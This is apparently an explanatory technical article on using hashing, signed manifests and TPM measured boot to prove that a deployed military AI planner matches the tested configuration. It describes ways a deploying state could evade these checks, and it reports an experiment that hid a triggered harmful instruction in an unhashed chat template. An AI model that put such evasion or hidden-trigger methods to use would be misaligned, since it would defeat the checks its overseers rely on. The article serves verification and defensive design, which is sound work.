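# Remote attestation that a deployed AI configuration matches the tested one

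## What attestation is meant to prove, and to whom

Remote attestation lets one computer send another signed evidence of what software the first is running. A bank's server can require this evidence before dealing with an unfamiliar machine, and a hospital can require it before releasing patient records. Researchers on arms control for AI have proposed a harder use, in which one state lets a rival test an AI system before putting it into service. Attestation would then show the rival that the system in service is still the one it tested.

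Suppose two rival states have agreed to test each other's military AI. One of them, the deploying state, has built a crisis planner, which advises commanders when war threatens. It brings the planner to a site both states accept, where experts from the testing state examine the planner's configuration for some weeks. The configuration is everything that determines how the system behaves apart from its live inputs. It includes the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), the numerical precision of the calculations, the inference code that runs the model, and the settings. It also includes the scaffold, which is the software around the model (system prompt, tools, memory, filters and the code that calls the model). In the tests the planner never recommends a first strike, partly because a filter in the scaffold blocks such advice. The deploying state then takes the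 planner home and installs it on a classified military network, which foreign inspectors may not access.

After deployment, the testing state cannot see the system that the test results describe. An engineer could delete the filter in a minute, rewrite one line of the system prompt, or load further-trained weights. The testing state wants evidence that nobody has made such changes, and the deploying state wants to provide it without handing over the weights.

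### Hashes, signatures, nonces and roots of trust

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of SHA-256, a common hash function that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. The calculation is quick, and the same text always gives the same string. Changing even one bit of the text produces a very different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the text or, in practice, find two texts that share a string.

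Finding a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2^256 attempts, but someone free to design both files would need only about 2^128. The difference matters between rivals because the deploying state builds the configuration before the test, so it could try to prepare a harmless version and a dangerous one with the same hash. But 2^128 is more than 10^38, which is far more attempts than any computer could make, so the hash is the soundest part of the scheme.

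A digital signature identifies who vouches for a message. The signer holds two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed. The check proves that the private key produced the signature but not where the key was at the time, so a state that copied the key out of a chip could sign anything on any machine.

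A signature also stays valid over time, so the deploying state could collect one accurate signed statement at installation and resend it every month for years. To prevent this, the testing state sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each challenge, and the signed answer must contain it.

Each of these checks depends on something else: the signature depends on the key, the key on the chip, and the chip on its manufacturer. This chain ends at the root of trust, the hardware and keys that the testing state must assume are sound for any of the evidence to be meaningful.

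### One exchange, from challenge to decision

The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, 2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's finding. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference-value provider supplies the measurements that an acceptable machine would show.

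For the crisis planner, the two states begin at the test site by hashing every part of the tested configuration and signing the list of hashes. The signed list is called a manifest. The testing state derives its reference values from the manifest. These are the measurements it expects to see if the machine runs the tested configuration. A measurement is a hash that a machine records as it loads a piece of software.

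Months later the testing state draws a nonce and sends it to the deploying state's server. Birkholz and colleagues separate the part of a machine that measures from the part that it measures, so that the planner cannot forge evidence about itself. The measuring part may use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. It takes the measurement m and the nonce n and signs the two together with a private key k that never leaves the hardware. The result is a quote:

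quote = (m, n, s), where s = Sign(k, m, n)

The quote goes back to the testing state's technical staff, who act as verifier and make three checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out these checks for AI systems that help public agencies score grant applications. The signature must be valid under a certificate chain that leads back to the chip's maker, whose certificate serves as the endorsement. The measurement m must match the reference value. The nonce n must be the one the staff just sent. If all three hold, the staff have evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software.

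They report this to their government, the relying party, which accepts the result, asks for an explanation or demands an inspection. Birkholz and colleagues allow one body to hold both roles. Separating the roles is somewhat useful between rivals, because deciding how to respond to a mismatch is only partly a technical matter. The mismatch could come from a security patch as easily as from a swapped model.

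The nonce shows that the machine signed the quote after the testing state drew the number, but not when the machine took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may measure its software at start-up, store the value and sign it much later, and that its state may change the moment after it signs. The verifier can establish only that the machine signed after the verifier sent the nonce and before it received the quote. Over an ordinary connection that interval can be under a second, but it could be days if a courier has to carry the nonce into a secure building and the quote out again.

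### A cloud customer and a rival state

Engineers developed attestation mostly for commerce, where the same roles fall to different people.

| Role | Cloud customer checks a provider | Testing state checks a deploying state |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The provider's server | A server on the deploying state's military network |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer | A manufacturer that one state or both may distrust |
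| Reference-value provider | The provider or the software's publisher | The testing state, from the record made at the test site |
| Verifier | The customer, or a service it chooses | The testing state's technical staff |
| Relying party | The customer, deciding whether to send data | The testing state's government, deciding whether the agreement holds |

Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt it has approved. A customer can compare that list with the machine's attestation quote. The provider has good reason to want an honest match, since the assurance is part of what it sells, and the customer can withhold its data without a good quote. But the state deploying the crisis planner may gain from a false match, and the planner will run whether or not the testing state accepts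 the quote.

Who owns the machine matters even more. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust devices that others own. Taken literally, that rule would disqualify the planner's server. Designers of commercial devices already have to consider untrusted owners. A phone's user, for instance, must not be able to extract the phone's keys and use them to forge evidence. But a phone's user has no national laboratory and cannot pressure the company that made the chip.

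Harack (2026) draws a similar line in *AI Verification*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. Harack, a researcher with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers confidential computing (the industry term for running work inside TEEs) probably good enough for commercial models. The evidence includes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code on data that each kept private, and all three could inspect the code. Harack would not rely on the same technology against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it, because it was not designed to withstand one. The participants in the demonstration were cooperating, so it did not test this kind of attack.

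### From inspected drones to model weights

Mittelsteadt's report brought hashing into the discussion of arms control for AI. It dealt with machines such as military drones, and with rules requiring a human to control the use of force. An inspector could open a drone's weapons subsystem and confirm that no AI could command it, but the owner could alter the code as soon as the inspector left. Mittelsteadt therefore proposed what the report calls sustained verification, in which the inspector hashes the approved code, keeps the hash, and compares it with a new hash at the next visit. The stored hash exposes no secrets, because nobody can turn it back into code. Mittelsteadt also imagined a "hashing device", fitted to the drone, that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result.

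Hashing was one of several anti-tamper methods in the proposal. Another was scrambling code so that it still runs but nobody can read it, which would let an inspector keep a full copy for comparison. Mittelsteadt expected these methods to deter and reveal tampering, not to make it impossible, and borrowed a standard of success from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze: detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

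Mittelsteadt discusses the danger that someone breaks the hash function and rightly rates it as immensely improbable, but this leaves the harder problem open. A device on a rival's drone hashes whatever bytes the drone presents to it, so the owner could store a clean copy of the inspected code for the device to read while running different code. Attestation tries to close this gap by making the hardware that loads the software also record what it loaded.

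Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the approach to AI models and come closest to the crisis planner's case. Their scheme uses a TEE to hash the weights and inference code during the evaluation and again in deployment, and the two hashes must match. They estimated that the technique was one to four years away, or late 2025 to late 2028. They were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough against a well-resourced state or whether the scheme would need new ones. They add that states could compare hashes without a TEE, but cheating would be easier. They assume that the developer takes part but not that it is honest, which makes the scheme well suited to rivals.

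### What a match has to establish

Matching is one piece of a larger problem, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide into four subgoals. A verifier has to establish that:

- the declared uses of AI chips are what the state says they are, so that outputs really came from the model it named (subgoal 1.A);
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require (1.B);
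- the declared data centres do no large undeclared work (2.A);
- there are no hidden data centres (2.B).

The tests at the agreed site serve subgoal 1.B. Attestation serves subgoal 1.A by tying the running planner to the tested one, but it cannot make up for poor tests. Bicakci similarly points out that attestation can show which model, prompt and scoring rules processed a grant application, but not that the score was fair.

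Baker and colleagues consider 1.A sufficient for a rule that only requires a state to run the model it claims to run. An agreement on a crisis planner would probably need more, because a perfect match on the tested planner gives little assurance if commanders take their advice from an untested one. Ruling that out is the purpose of 2.A and 2.B. Baker and colleagues think a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheater will choose the easiest gap.

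The planner's small size adds to the difficulty. Their framework is built for activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, whereas a planner for one headquarters might need only a few servers. They think only two of the approaches they survey might work for small deployments: security features inside the chips, and taps on the connections between them.

For a quote from the military network to tell the testing state what it wants to know, five claims have to be true together.

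1. The fingerprint covers all that the testing state examined. If the manifest lists the weights and leaves out the filter, the quote will still match after an engineer deletes the filter.

2. The machine recorded its software truthfully. The measurement has to come from the code and weights that the machine actually loaded, and it has to remain accurate while the planner runs, perhaps for months after start-up.

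3. The signature can be trusted. The private key must have stayed inside a genuine chip, and the endorser must not have vouched for a false one. A state that obtains a key, by physical attack or by pressure on a manufacturer, can sign any measurement it wants.

4. The machine that answered does the real work, and no other system replaces it. An honest server could sit in a rack answering challenges while commanders consult something else.

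5. The evidence can leave a secret network. The planner's network has an air gap, meaning that nothing connects it to the outside world, so someone has to carry the nonce in and the quote out. The deploying state may also object to the contents of an honest quote. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence of this kind reveals a good deal about a machine's internal state, and that an attacker who learns of a weak firmware version can aim better.

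## Hashing and signing the weights and the scaffold

The testing state's experts reach a finding on site about one particular configuration, which may contain hundreds of files and a terabyte of data. Engineers hash each file, combine the hashes into one fingerprint and sign it.

### A manifest for the crisis planner

Suppose the planner's manifest has six items. The table uses invented hashes, shortened to six characters. The third column shows what the two states recorded at the test site. The fourth shows what a verifier receives months later, after an engineer has changed "must" to "may" in the system prompt's sentence "You must offer an option short of force".

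| Item | Contents | At the test | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | 200 files of 5 gigabytes each | 8c1f02 | 8c1f02 |
| 2. Tokenizer | The table that splits text into units the model can read, and the chat template that lays out each conversation | 41d7ae | 41d7ae |
| 3. Inference engine | The code that runs the model, with its libraries | e09b35 | e09b35 |
| 4. Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), length limits, numerical precision | 7730cc | 7730cc |
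| 5. System prompt | The planner's standing instructions | 2fa6d8 | **b7103c** |
| 6. Tools and filter | The tool list, the tools' code, and the filter that blocks first-strike advice | c58e19 | c58e19 |
| Root | One hash for the whole configuration | 93e4b1 | **0d5c7f** |

The root comes from a hash tree. Call the six hashes h1 to h6, and let || mean joining two strings end to end. The computer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains:

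a = H(h1 || h2), b = H(h3 || h4), c = H(h5 || h6)

d = H(a || b)

root = H(d || c)

The new word changes h5, and therefore c and the root, while a, b and d stay the same. Both states signed the old root, so their signatures are not valid for the new one. A verifier that receives only the root can tell that something has changed. With the six hashes, it can also tell that the change is in the prompt, but not which word changed or whether the change matters.

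In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built six-part manifests of this kind for AI agents and altered one part at a time. In one run with an altered prompt, the prompt's hash began c23ca1 in the declared manifest and f957c9 in the running system, and the other five hashes matched. Across the 7,560 examples in their main study, the mismatch was always in the part they had altered, and the unaltered systems always matched in full.

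For six items, a tree has little advantage over hashing the whole list at once. It becomes useful when one state wants to show the other a single file. To prove that the filter still belongs to the signed configuration, the deploying state can hand over the filter with two hashes, h5 and d. The testing state hashes the filter to get h6, combines h6 with h5 to get c, combines c with d to get the root, and compares that with the signed root. With 1,024 files in the tree, the same proof would take ten hashes.

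*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for all of a model's files, because separate signatures can become inconsistent. Before signing, the signer puts the manifest into an agreed standard form, since two computers could otherwise list the same settings in a different order and get different hashes. The manifest must list each hash with its file's name, or someone could swap two files without changing the set of hashes. The verifier must also reject any file that the manifest does not list. Otherwise, an inference engine that loads every plug-in in a folder would load a newly added one while all six hashes still matched.

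### Hashing a terabyte

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. A single modern processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 gigabytes a second:

10^12 bytes ÷ (2 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 500 seconds, or a little over 8 minutes

Each step of SHA-256 depends on the one before, so extra cores speed up hashing a long file only if it is split into pieces. Sixteen cores hashing separate pieces could in principle finish in about 31 seconds, but a fast solid-state drive reads only about 7 gigabytes a second, so hashing from disk would take about 2 minutes 20 seconds. CoSAI therefore suggests one hash per file for large models and one hash per portion of a file for the very largest. The two states would have to agree on the size of the pieces, because a different size gives a different root.

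*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in a system for auditing cloud providers that fine-tune and run models. The system splits each large array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the AI chip itself, and combines the results. Speed matters more there than for the planner because the system hashes intermediate results repeatedly during training. The planner's weights need to be hashed only when they are loaded, so a delay of a few minutes at start-up matters little.

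### What changes after the test

All six items are files that exist before the planner starts, but some of their hashes stay valid longer than others. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, notes that a hash of the weights stays valid until someone retrains the model, whereas a hash of the system prompt may describe only one session or task. Other influences on the planner's advice are never fixed in a file that the two states could hash in advance.

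Retrieved documents are the clearest case. A crisis planner would presumably read intelligence reports that arrive hourly. If it searches a fixed library, the manifest can include a hash of the library. For a live feed, the manifest can fix the search code, the ranking rule and the list of permitted sources. The planner can also record a hash of each document it reads for inspectors to check later. The manifest can't fix the content of future reports, and one of them could contain text that steers the model.

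An agent's memory also changes with use. The states can hash the memory as it stood at the start, M0, together with the code that updates it, U. Each later memory then follows from a rule:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the planner's input at step t. An auditor with a log of the inputs could replay the updates and compare the result, provided the rule always gives the same output for the same input. If the model summarises the memory, the updates may not meet that condition unless the log also records the random choices. Wiping the memory every week is cruder but easier to check. Even if the system follows the update rule exactly, after six months its memory can be in a state that nobody tested.

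When a tool runs on another machine, the tool list fixes the tool's name and description but not the code that runs there. The best fix is to move the tool onto the planner's own server and hash its code, as item 6 assumes. Failing that, the planner can keep signed records of its calls. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a small signed manifest for every tool request, recording which model requested which tool, with what access and when. The hashing and signing are exactly repeatable even though the model's output is not. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) places a wrapper around the agent that issues a signed receipt for each outside call and rejects calls to undeclared tools. Both schemes record what the agent requested, but neither can show that the remote tool computed its answer honestly. The wrapper also runs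 on the deploying state's machine, so the configuration's manifest would have to include its code.

The widest gap is a model that the planner calls over a network, because the manifest may fix only its address. Su and colleagues note earlier work which found that a commercial model's behaviour changed substantially within months under an unchanged name. The states could require the second model's server to have its own manifest and produce its own quotes, or they could forbid such calls. Forbidding them seems better for a system that advises on war, since each additional server raises the same problems of proof.

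### Harmless patches and hidden changes

A hash does not distinguish minor changes from major ones. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without altering its meaning, and separately installed a minor patch to a software library. Each change broke the hash match, although the system made the same decision on all 120 test tasks. Converting the weights to a lower numerical precision for a different chip would also break the match, unless a machine that both sides trust certified the conversion.

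The same experiment shows the opposite error. Su and colleagues had left the temperature and the chat template out of their manifest, so every hash still matched when they changed either one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and inserting an instruction into the chat template changed 77.5% of them. A new database of enemy positions could likewise change the planner's outputs without changing any hash, if the manifest covers the search code but not the data.

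Su and colleagues then tried a more deliberate deception by adding an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary tests, but gave harmful answers to 81% of 58 prompts with the trigger. The hash exposed the change because the manifest included the system prompt. When they moved the instruction into the chat template, the hashes matched as well, and the rate of harmful answers was 86.2%.

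The models in these experiments were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were synthetic. But the central result hardly depends on model size, since a hash cannot detect a change to an unhashed file. Hashing the chat template, as item 2 of the planner's manifest does, fixes that particular omission. A rival state is harder to guard against than a careless engineer, though, because the deploying state designed the system and knows what the manifest omits. The testing state would do better to start from a hash of all the server's software and require the deploying state to justify each exclusion.

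### Rules for updates

The more a manifest covers, the more often it will fail to match for innocent reasons. A treaty therefore needs a rule for updates, and the choice of rule affects security more than the choice of hash function does.

The simplest rule requires an exact match, so any new root is a violation until the testing state approves it. This rule is hard to dispute, but when a security flaw is found in a military system, the deploying state must either leave it unpatched until the testing state approves the patch or break the agreement. If engineers patch the inference engine every month, the testing state will keep receiving alarms about harmless changes and may stop taking alarms seriously.

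A list of tested builds is more flexible. The testing state examines several configurations at the site, perhaps the current one, a fallback and a version with the next round of patches, and accepts a quote that matches any of them. The list should name whole configurations rather than their parts, because three engines, four prompts and two sets of tools make 24 combinations, and the testers may have tried only five. Builds also need an expiry date, or the deploying state could return to an old version after someone has found a way around its filter.

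The third policy is to retest after named kinds of change. New weights, a new prompt or a new filter might require another site visit, while a library patch might require only notice and a copy of the altered code. Hashing each item separately makes this workable, because the hash that doesn't match shows which item changed and therefore which rule applies. However, a state could disguise a serious change as a minor one.

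Retesting cannot remove that danger if the testers look only at outputs. Su and colleagues prove that after N tests on randomly drawn inputs, the chance of flagging the altered system can exceed the chance of wrongly flagging the original by at most Nε. Here ε is the average difference between the old and new systems' output distributions over the test inputs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If ε is one in a million, the gap between the two chances is at most one percentage point after 10,000 tests. If the change never shows on the test inputs, ε is 0 and no number of tests will help. This limit does not apply to testers who may read the altered files, so a retesting rule should give them the old and new versions side by side.

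Combining the policies looks most workable for the crisis planner, with an exact match required for the weights, prompt, settings and filter, and a list of tested builds allowed for the engine and other software. Urgent security patches could go in at once, with a deadline of a few days for showing the testing state what changed.

### Committing to a secret configuration

The deploying state may object to the testing state keeping the hashes, because some of them can reveal the contents they were meant to protect. Mittelsteadt's claim that a stored hash exposes no secrets is true only for a file nobody can guess. A settings file might contain four numbers, each with 50 plausible values, for a total of 50^4, or 6.25 million, possible files. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. Weights are far too large to guess, but if the planner uses a published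 open-weight model, the testing state can identify it by hashing the public files.

The standard remedy is to mix in a random value, or salt, before hashing:

Commit = H(manifest || random value)

The random value should be long, for instance 256 bits, and the deploying state should keep it secret. A rival who guesses the manifest correctly then cannot confirm the guess without also guessing the random value from 2^256 possibilities. Once the state has handed over the commitment, it cannot pass off another manifest as the original, because it would need a second pair of manifest and random value with the same hash, which nobody can find in practice. During a dispute, the state can open the commitment by revealing the manifest and the random value.

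At the test site, the testing state has to watch a machine it trusts compute the commitment from the files under test. Otherwise the deploying state could seal the wrong manifest in the envelope. Later, the planner's server can store the random value, recompute the commitment from the files it loads and include the result in its quote. The testing state compares the 64-character commitment in the quote with the one it took home from the test, and never needs the hashes of the separate files.

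A tree needs a separate salt, or random value, for each item. To reveal the filter, as in the proof above, the deploying state must also supply h5, the hash of the system prompt. Without a salt, a rival with a good idea of the prompt's wording could test its guesses against h5. With separate salts, the deploying state can reveal the filter and its salt while keeping the other items and their salts secret. Even with salts, a new commitment shows that something in a classified system has changed.

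### Public logs of builds

Apple took nearly the opposite approach with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the design at the 2024 launch, commits the company to publishing the measurements of all code on the servers in an append-only log. Apple also promises to publish the software images behind the measurements, so that anyone can check that the two match. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it.

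Logs of this kind usually use hash trees. Each new entry produces a new root, and anyone who kept an old root can check that the new tree still contains all the old entries in the same order. Apple therefore cannot remove a release from the log undetected. It could still log a bad release, and the protection against that is that outside researchers are likely to find the fault. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, and in the meantime a user's phone may trust a build that no outsider has examined.

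In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would extend to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA chips. Apple keeps sole authority to approve the software and promises to publish these binaries as well. It has also added an append-only ledger of the machines that belong to the service.

A military network could keep little of this openness. The deploying state will not publish its planner for outsiders to inspect, and the testing state has no requests to withhold from a bad build unless the treaty gives it control of a decryption key. The two states could still use the same kind of log, with salted commitments as entries. They would add one entry for each approved build, both sign it, and each keep a copy of the log. Neither could later deny approving a build or backdate one. The quality of each build would depend entirely on the tests at the site, because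 no outside researchers would inspect it.

### What a signature proves

Model publishers already sign their work in much the way the two states would. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its hash and includes one digital signature covering the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature file is separate from the model, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype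 that signs models automatically as their authors upload them.

OMS lets a publisher sign with its organisation's own certificates, a bare key pair, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the signer's online identity through short-lived certificates. CoSAI favours short-lived certificates because someone who steals a long-lived key can keep signing malicious files. Two states would more likely use their own keys, held in secure hardware, an option that the *model-signing 1.1.1* software also supports.

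The two states should not use a shared secret key, although it would be faster. Either state could then have produced any signature, so neither could prove to a third party that the other had signed. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of instructions passed between AI agents, had the same problem and replaced its shared key with a separate key pair for each agent. As expected, verification then rejected all 900 one-byte changes to signed manifests and all 600 signatures made with another agent's key.

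A valid signature on the planner's manifest proves that the holder of a particular key approved that exact list of files. CoSAI distinguishes several claims a signer might attach. The deploying state could sign an integrity claim that these are the files it brought to the site. The testing state could sign a property claim that the configuration with this root passed a given set of tests. A signature can be valid even if the tests were poor or the list left out the chat template.

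A signature also does not prove that any machine is running the files. CoSAI says the guarantee covers the time between signing and verification, and therefore advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it into memory. A company that downloads a model can follow that advice, because it runs the check on its own computer and wants a true answer. On the planner's server, the deploying state's staff would run the check, and they could run it on the signed files and then load others, the same trick that a drone's owner could use on a hashing device.

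## Measured boot: recording what the machine loads

Measured boot makes it harder to hash one set of files and load another, because the machine itself hashes each piece of software as it starts. The code already running hashes the next piece, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then hands over control. By the time the crisis planner answers its first question, the TPM holds a record of the whole sequence, and later software cannot erase earlier entries.

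### From power-on to a loaded model

The sequence has to start with code that nothing else has measured. On many servers, this is a small program that the manufacturer built into the processor or chipset so that nobody can rewrite it. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this code the root of trust for measurement in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF guide to attesting routers and similar equipment. They point out that if the first entry it records is false, the whole chain that follows is in doubt.

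The table shows how the planner's server might start. A TPM has 24 registers for measurements, according to Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024). The register numbers in the table follow the usual convention for PCs and Linux servers.

| Software or data, in order of loading | What hashes it | TPM register |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable first code | Nothing | None |
| Firmware, which sets up the hardware | The first code | 0 |
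| Bootloader, which finds the operating system | The firmware | 4 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system, with its start-up options | The bootloader | 8 and 9 |
| Container, a package that holds the inference server and its libraries | The kernel | 10 |
| Inference server | The kernel | 10 |
| Weights, system prompt, settings and filter | The inference server or a separate loader | The designers' choice |

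Separate registers let engineers update one layer without changing the recorded values of the others. The registers record settings as well as code. For example, GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, records the commands it runs in register 8, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*. Starting the same kernel with a different option therefore changes that register's value.

### The extend rule

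One register may have to record thousands of measurements, but it has room for only one hash. The TPM therefore combines each new measurement with the value already there:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard for these chips, calls this operation "extend". Apart from a reset, it is the only way to change a register. Suppose the server records its firmware, bootloader and kernel in a single register that starts at zero. With invented hashes, again shortened to six characters, the three steps are:

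Firmware: H(000000 || a41c9e) = 5be207

Bootloader: H(5be207 || 17f3d0) = c908b4

Kernel: H(c908b4 || e25a66) = 3d71fa

The final value depends on all three measurements and on their order. If the kernel's hash were added before the bootloader's, the second step would be H(5be207 || e25a66), and that value and every later one would differ. Order matters for security because software that runs early can tamper with whatever runs after it. A diagnostic tool may be harmless once the kernel has locked down the machine's memory, but if it ran first, it could rewrite the kernel.

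Now suppose an engineer installs a bootloader that alters the kernel in memory. The firmware hashes this bootloader before running it, so the register becomes, say, 90be13 instead of c908b4. The altered bootloader then controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement it likes, including the correct hash of the original kernel. But to reach the expected final value it would need an x such that

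H(90be13 || x) = 3d71fa

Nobody can find such an x in practice, so the bootloader can add entries to the record but cannot remove the entry that exposes it.

This protection works only against software that runs later. The TPM accepts any hash it is sent and cannot check that the hash matches the code now running. If the deploying state could replace the first code that runs, it could have that code send the TPM all the expected hashes and then load different software.

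A restart returns the boot registers to their starting values, and the first code to run starts the record again. Software can also reset a few registers while the machine is running, if the platform's rules allow it. On PCs, register 23 is one of these, and the convention sets it aside for applications. It is a poor place to record the planner's weights, because someone in control of the server could load other weights, reset the register and enter the expected hash.

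### Replaying the event log

A register can show that something has changed but not what. The machine therefore also keeps an event log in ordinary memory, with one entry for each measurement, giving the register, the hash and a short description. The value m in a TPM's quote is a single hash of the selected registers. To check the log against it, the verifier:

1. sets up its own copy of the registers at their starting values;
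2. extends them with every hash in the log, in order;
3. joins the results, hashes them and compares the answer with m;
4. compares each hash in the log with the reference values.

The log doesn't need separate protection, because deleting or altering a hash produces the wrong answer at step 3. The log's descriptions are less reliable, because for many events the hash covers the software but not the description beside it. A verifier should therefore identify software by its hash. It should also check which registers the quote includes, because a quote that covers only registers 0 to 7 could match and still contain no evidence about the container or the weights.

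strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, a page from an open-source networking project, prints the log of a computer running Ubuntu Linux, with 136 entries that went into registers. Fedorkow and colleagues explain that the early stages run one at a time in a known order, so the verifier can work out the final value in advance and skip the log. Once the operating system is running, programs start in varying order and the verifier needs the log to reconstruct the result. The open-source verifier Keylime's *Attestation Security* page lists support for logs from both phases.

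The log is also the evidence the deploying state would least like to share, since its entries can reveal which software versions a military server uses. The planner's designers could avoid much of this disclosure by starting every program in a fixed order, because the testing state would then need only the final register values.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot also checks each stage before running it, but it looks for a valid signature from an approved key and refuses to run software that lacks one. Measured boot records each stage's hash and runs the stage whether or not anyone has signed it. If an attacker puts a malicious bootloader on a laptop, secure boot should stop it, whereas measured boot alone would let it run but keep its hash as evidence.

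The testing state needs measured boot. With secure boot, the machine's owner normally chooses the approved keys, so the deploying state could sign an altered kernel and the server would accept it. Measured boot records a hash of the kernel, which changes if the kernel is altered, no matter who signed it.

Secure boot also helps when checks are far apart. If the testing state receives one quote a month, the deploying state could run another system for three weeks and return to the tested one before the next challenge. The two states could make that harder by restricting the server to software signed with a key they control jointly. The deploying state might still replace the key, but the firmware records the approved keys and the secure boot settings in register 7, so a quote would show whether the restriction was in force when the server last started.

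### Measuring the weights and prompts

Ordinary boot measurement stops at about the point where the kernel takes over. The firmware and bootloader never read the planner's weights or filter, so deleting the filter would not change any register they use. Later software has to measure these files explicitly.

On Linux, the usual tool is the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs or another file covered by IMA's rules opens, IMA hashes the file, adds a log entry and extends register 10. Typical rules cover programs, libraries and kernel modules, so the planner's engineers would have to add rules for the system prompt, the settings and the filter. The rules themselves also need to be measured, or someone could remove the filter's rule without being detected.

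Code in languages such as Python is harder to cover. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, warn that IMA may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while it runs. Their draft framework, from MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the US government) and two companies, recommends keeping filter rules and system prompts in separate files, so that a changed rule appears as a change to one file rather than to the whole container.

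Spina and colleagues consider hashing files of more than 100 gigabytes at start-up too slow, so they would instead store the weights under authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if somebody without the key has altered the file. They call this equivalent to hashing, which is true against an outsider, but the deploying state holds the key and could use it to encrypt different weights. Under the framework, the evidence should include a digest of the weights, but if this is only the encryption's own check value, a key holder may be able to make two files that share it. The testing state should insist on an ordinary hash, which is worth the few minutes it adds at start-up.

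The planner's loader could read the weights and the other items in the manifest into memory, compute the salted commitment, extend a register with it, and start the model from those same bytes. If the loader instead hashed the files on disk and then read them again to start the model, someone could swap the files between the two reads.

The planner might instead run in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the server. Intel's and Arm's designs both give each of these machines four runtime registers that follow the extend rule. AMD's design measures only the initial contents of the virtual machine, so later measurements need a virtual TPM, which imitates the chip in software. Intel notes that a virtual TPM typically runs in the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. The deploying state controls the hypervisor on the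 planner's server, so the virtual TPM would have to run inside the isolated region.

Designers who run short of registers can make more. According to its documentation, systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, creates extra registers in the TPM's permanent memory. Anyone with access to the chip can delete an extra register and recreate it at zero. To expose this, systemd records each register's identity in register 9 and permits the first write only early in boot. One of the extra registers records every user who logs in. The planner's server should rarely need a login, so the testing state could ask for an explanation whenever that register changes.

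### Gaps in the boot record

Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as measuring all code that runs during start-up and any setting that affects security. Real machines fall short of this goal. Firmware is supposed to measure the table that describes the hardware before passing it to the operating system, but the developers of systemd found that on many machines it does not. One part of the table can carry passwords and settings, so the deploying state could use it to change how the tested software behaves without changing any hash. systemd now measures the most sensitive parts itself.

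By default, systemd makes its later measurements only if the machine started through systemd's own boot component. A verifier should therefore treat a missing log entry as seriously as a wrong one.

Disks, network cards and the controller that lets staff manage a server remotely run their own firmware, which the main processor might not measure. Some of these devices can write directly to the server's memory. During the weeks at the test site, the testing state's experts could list every such device and require the deploying state to measure, remove or disable it.

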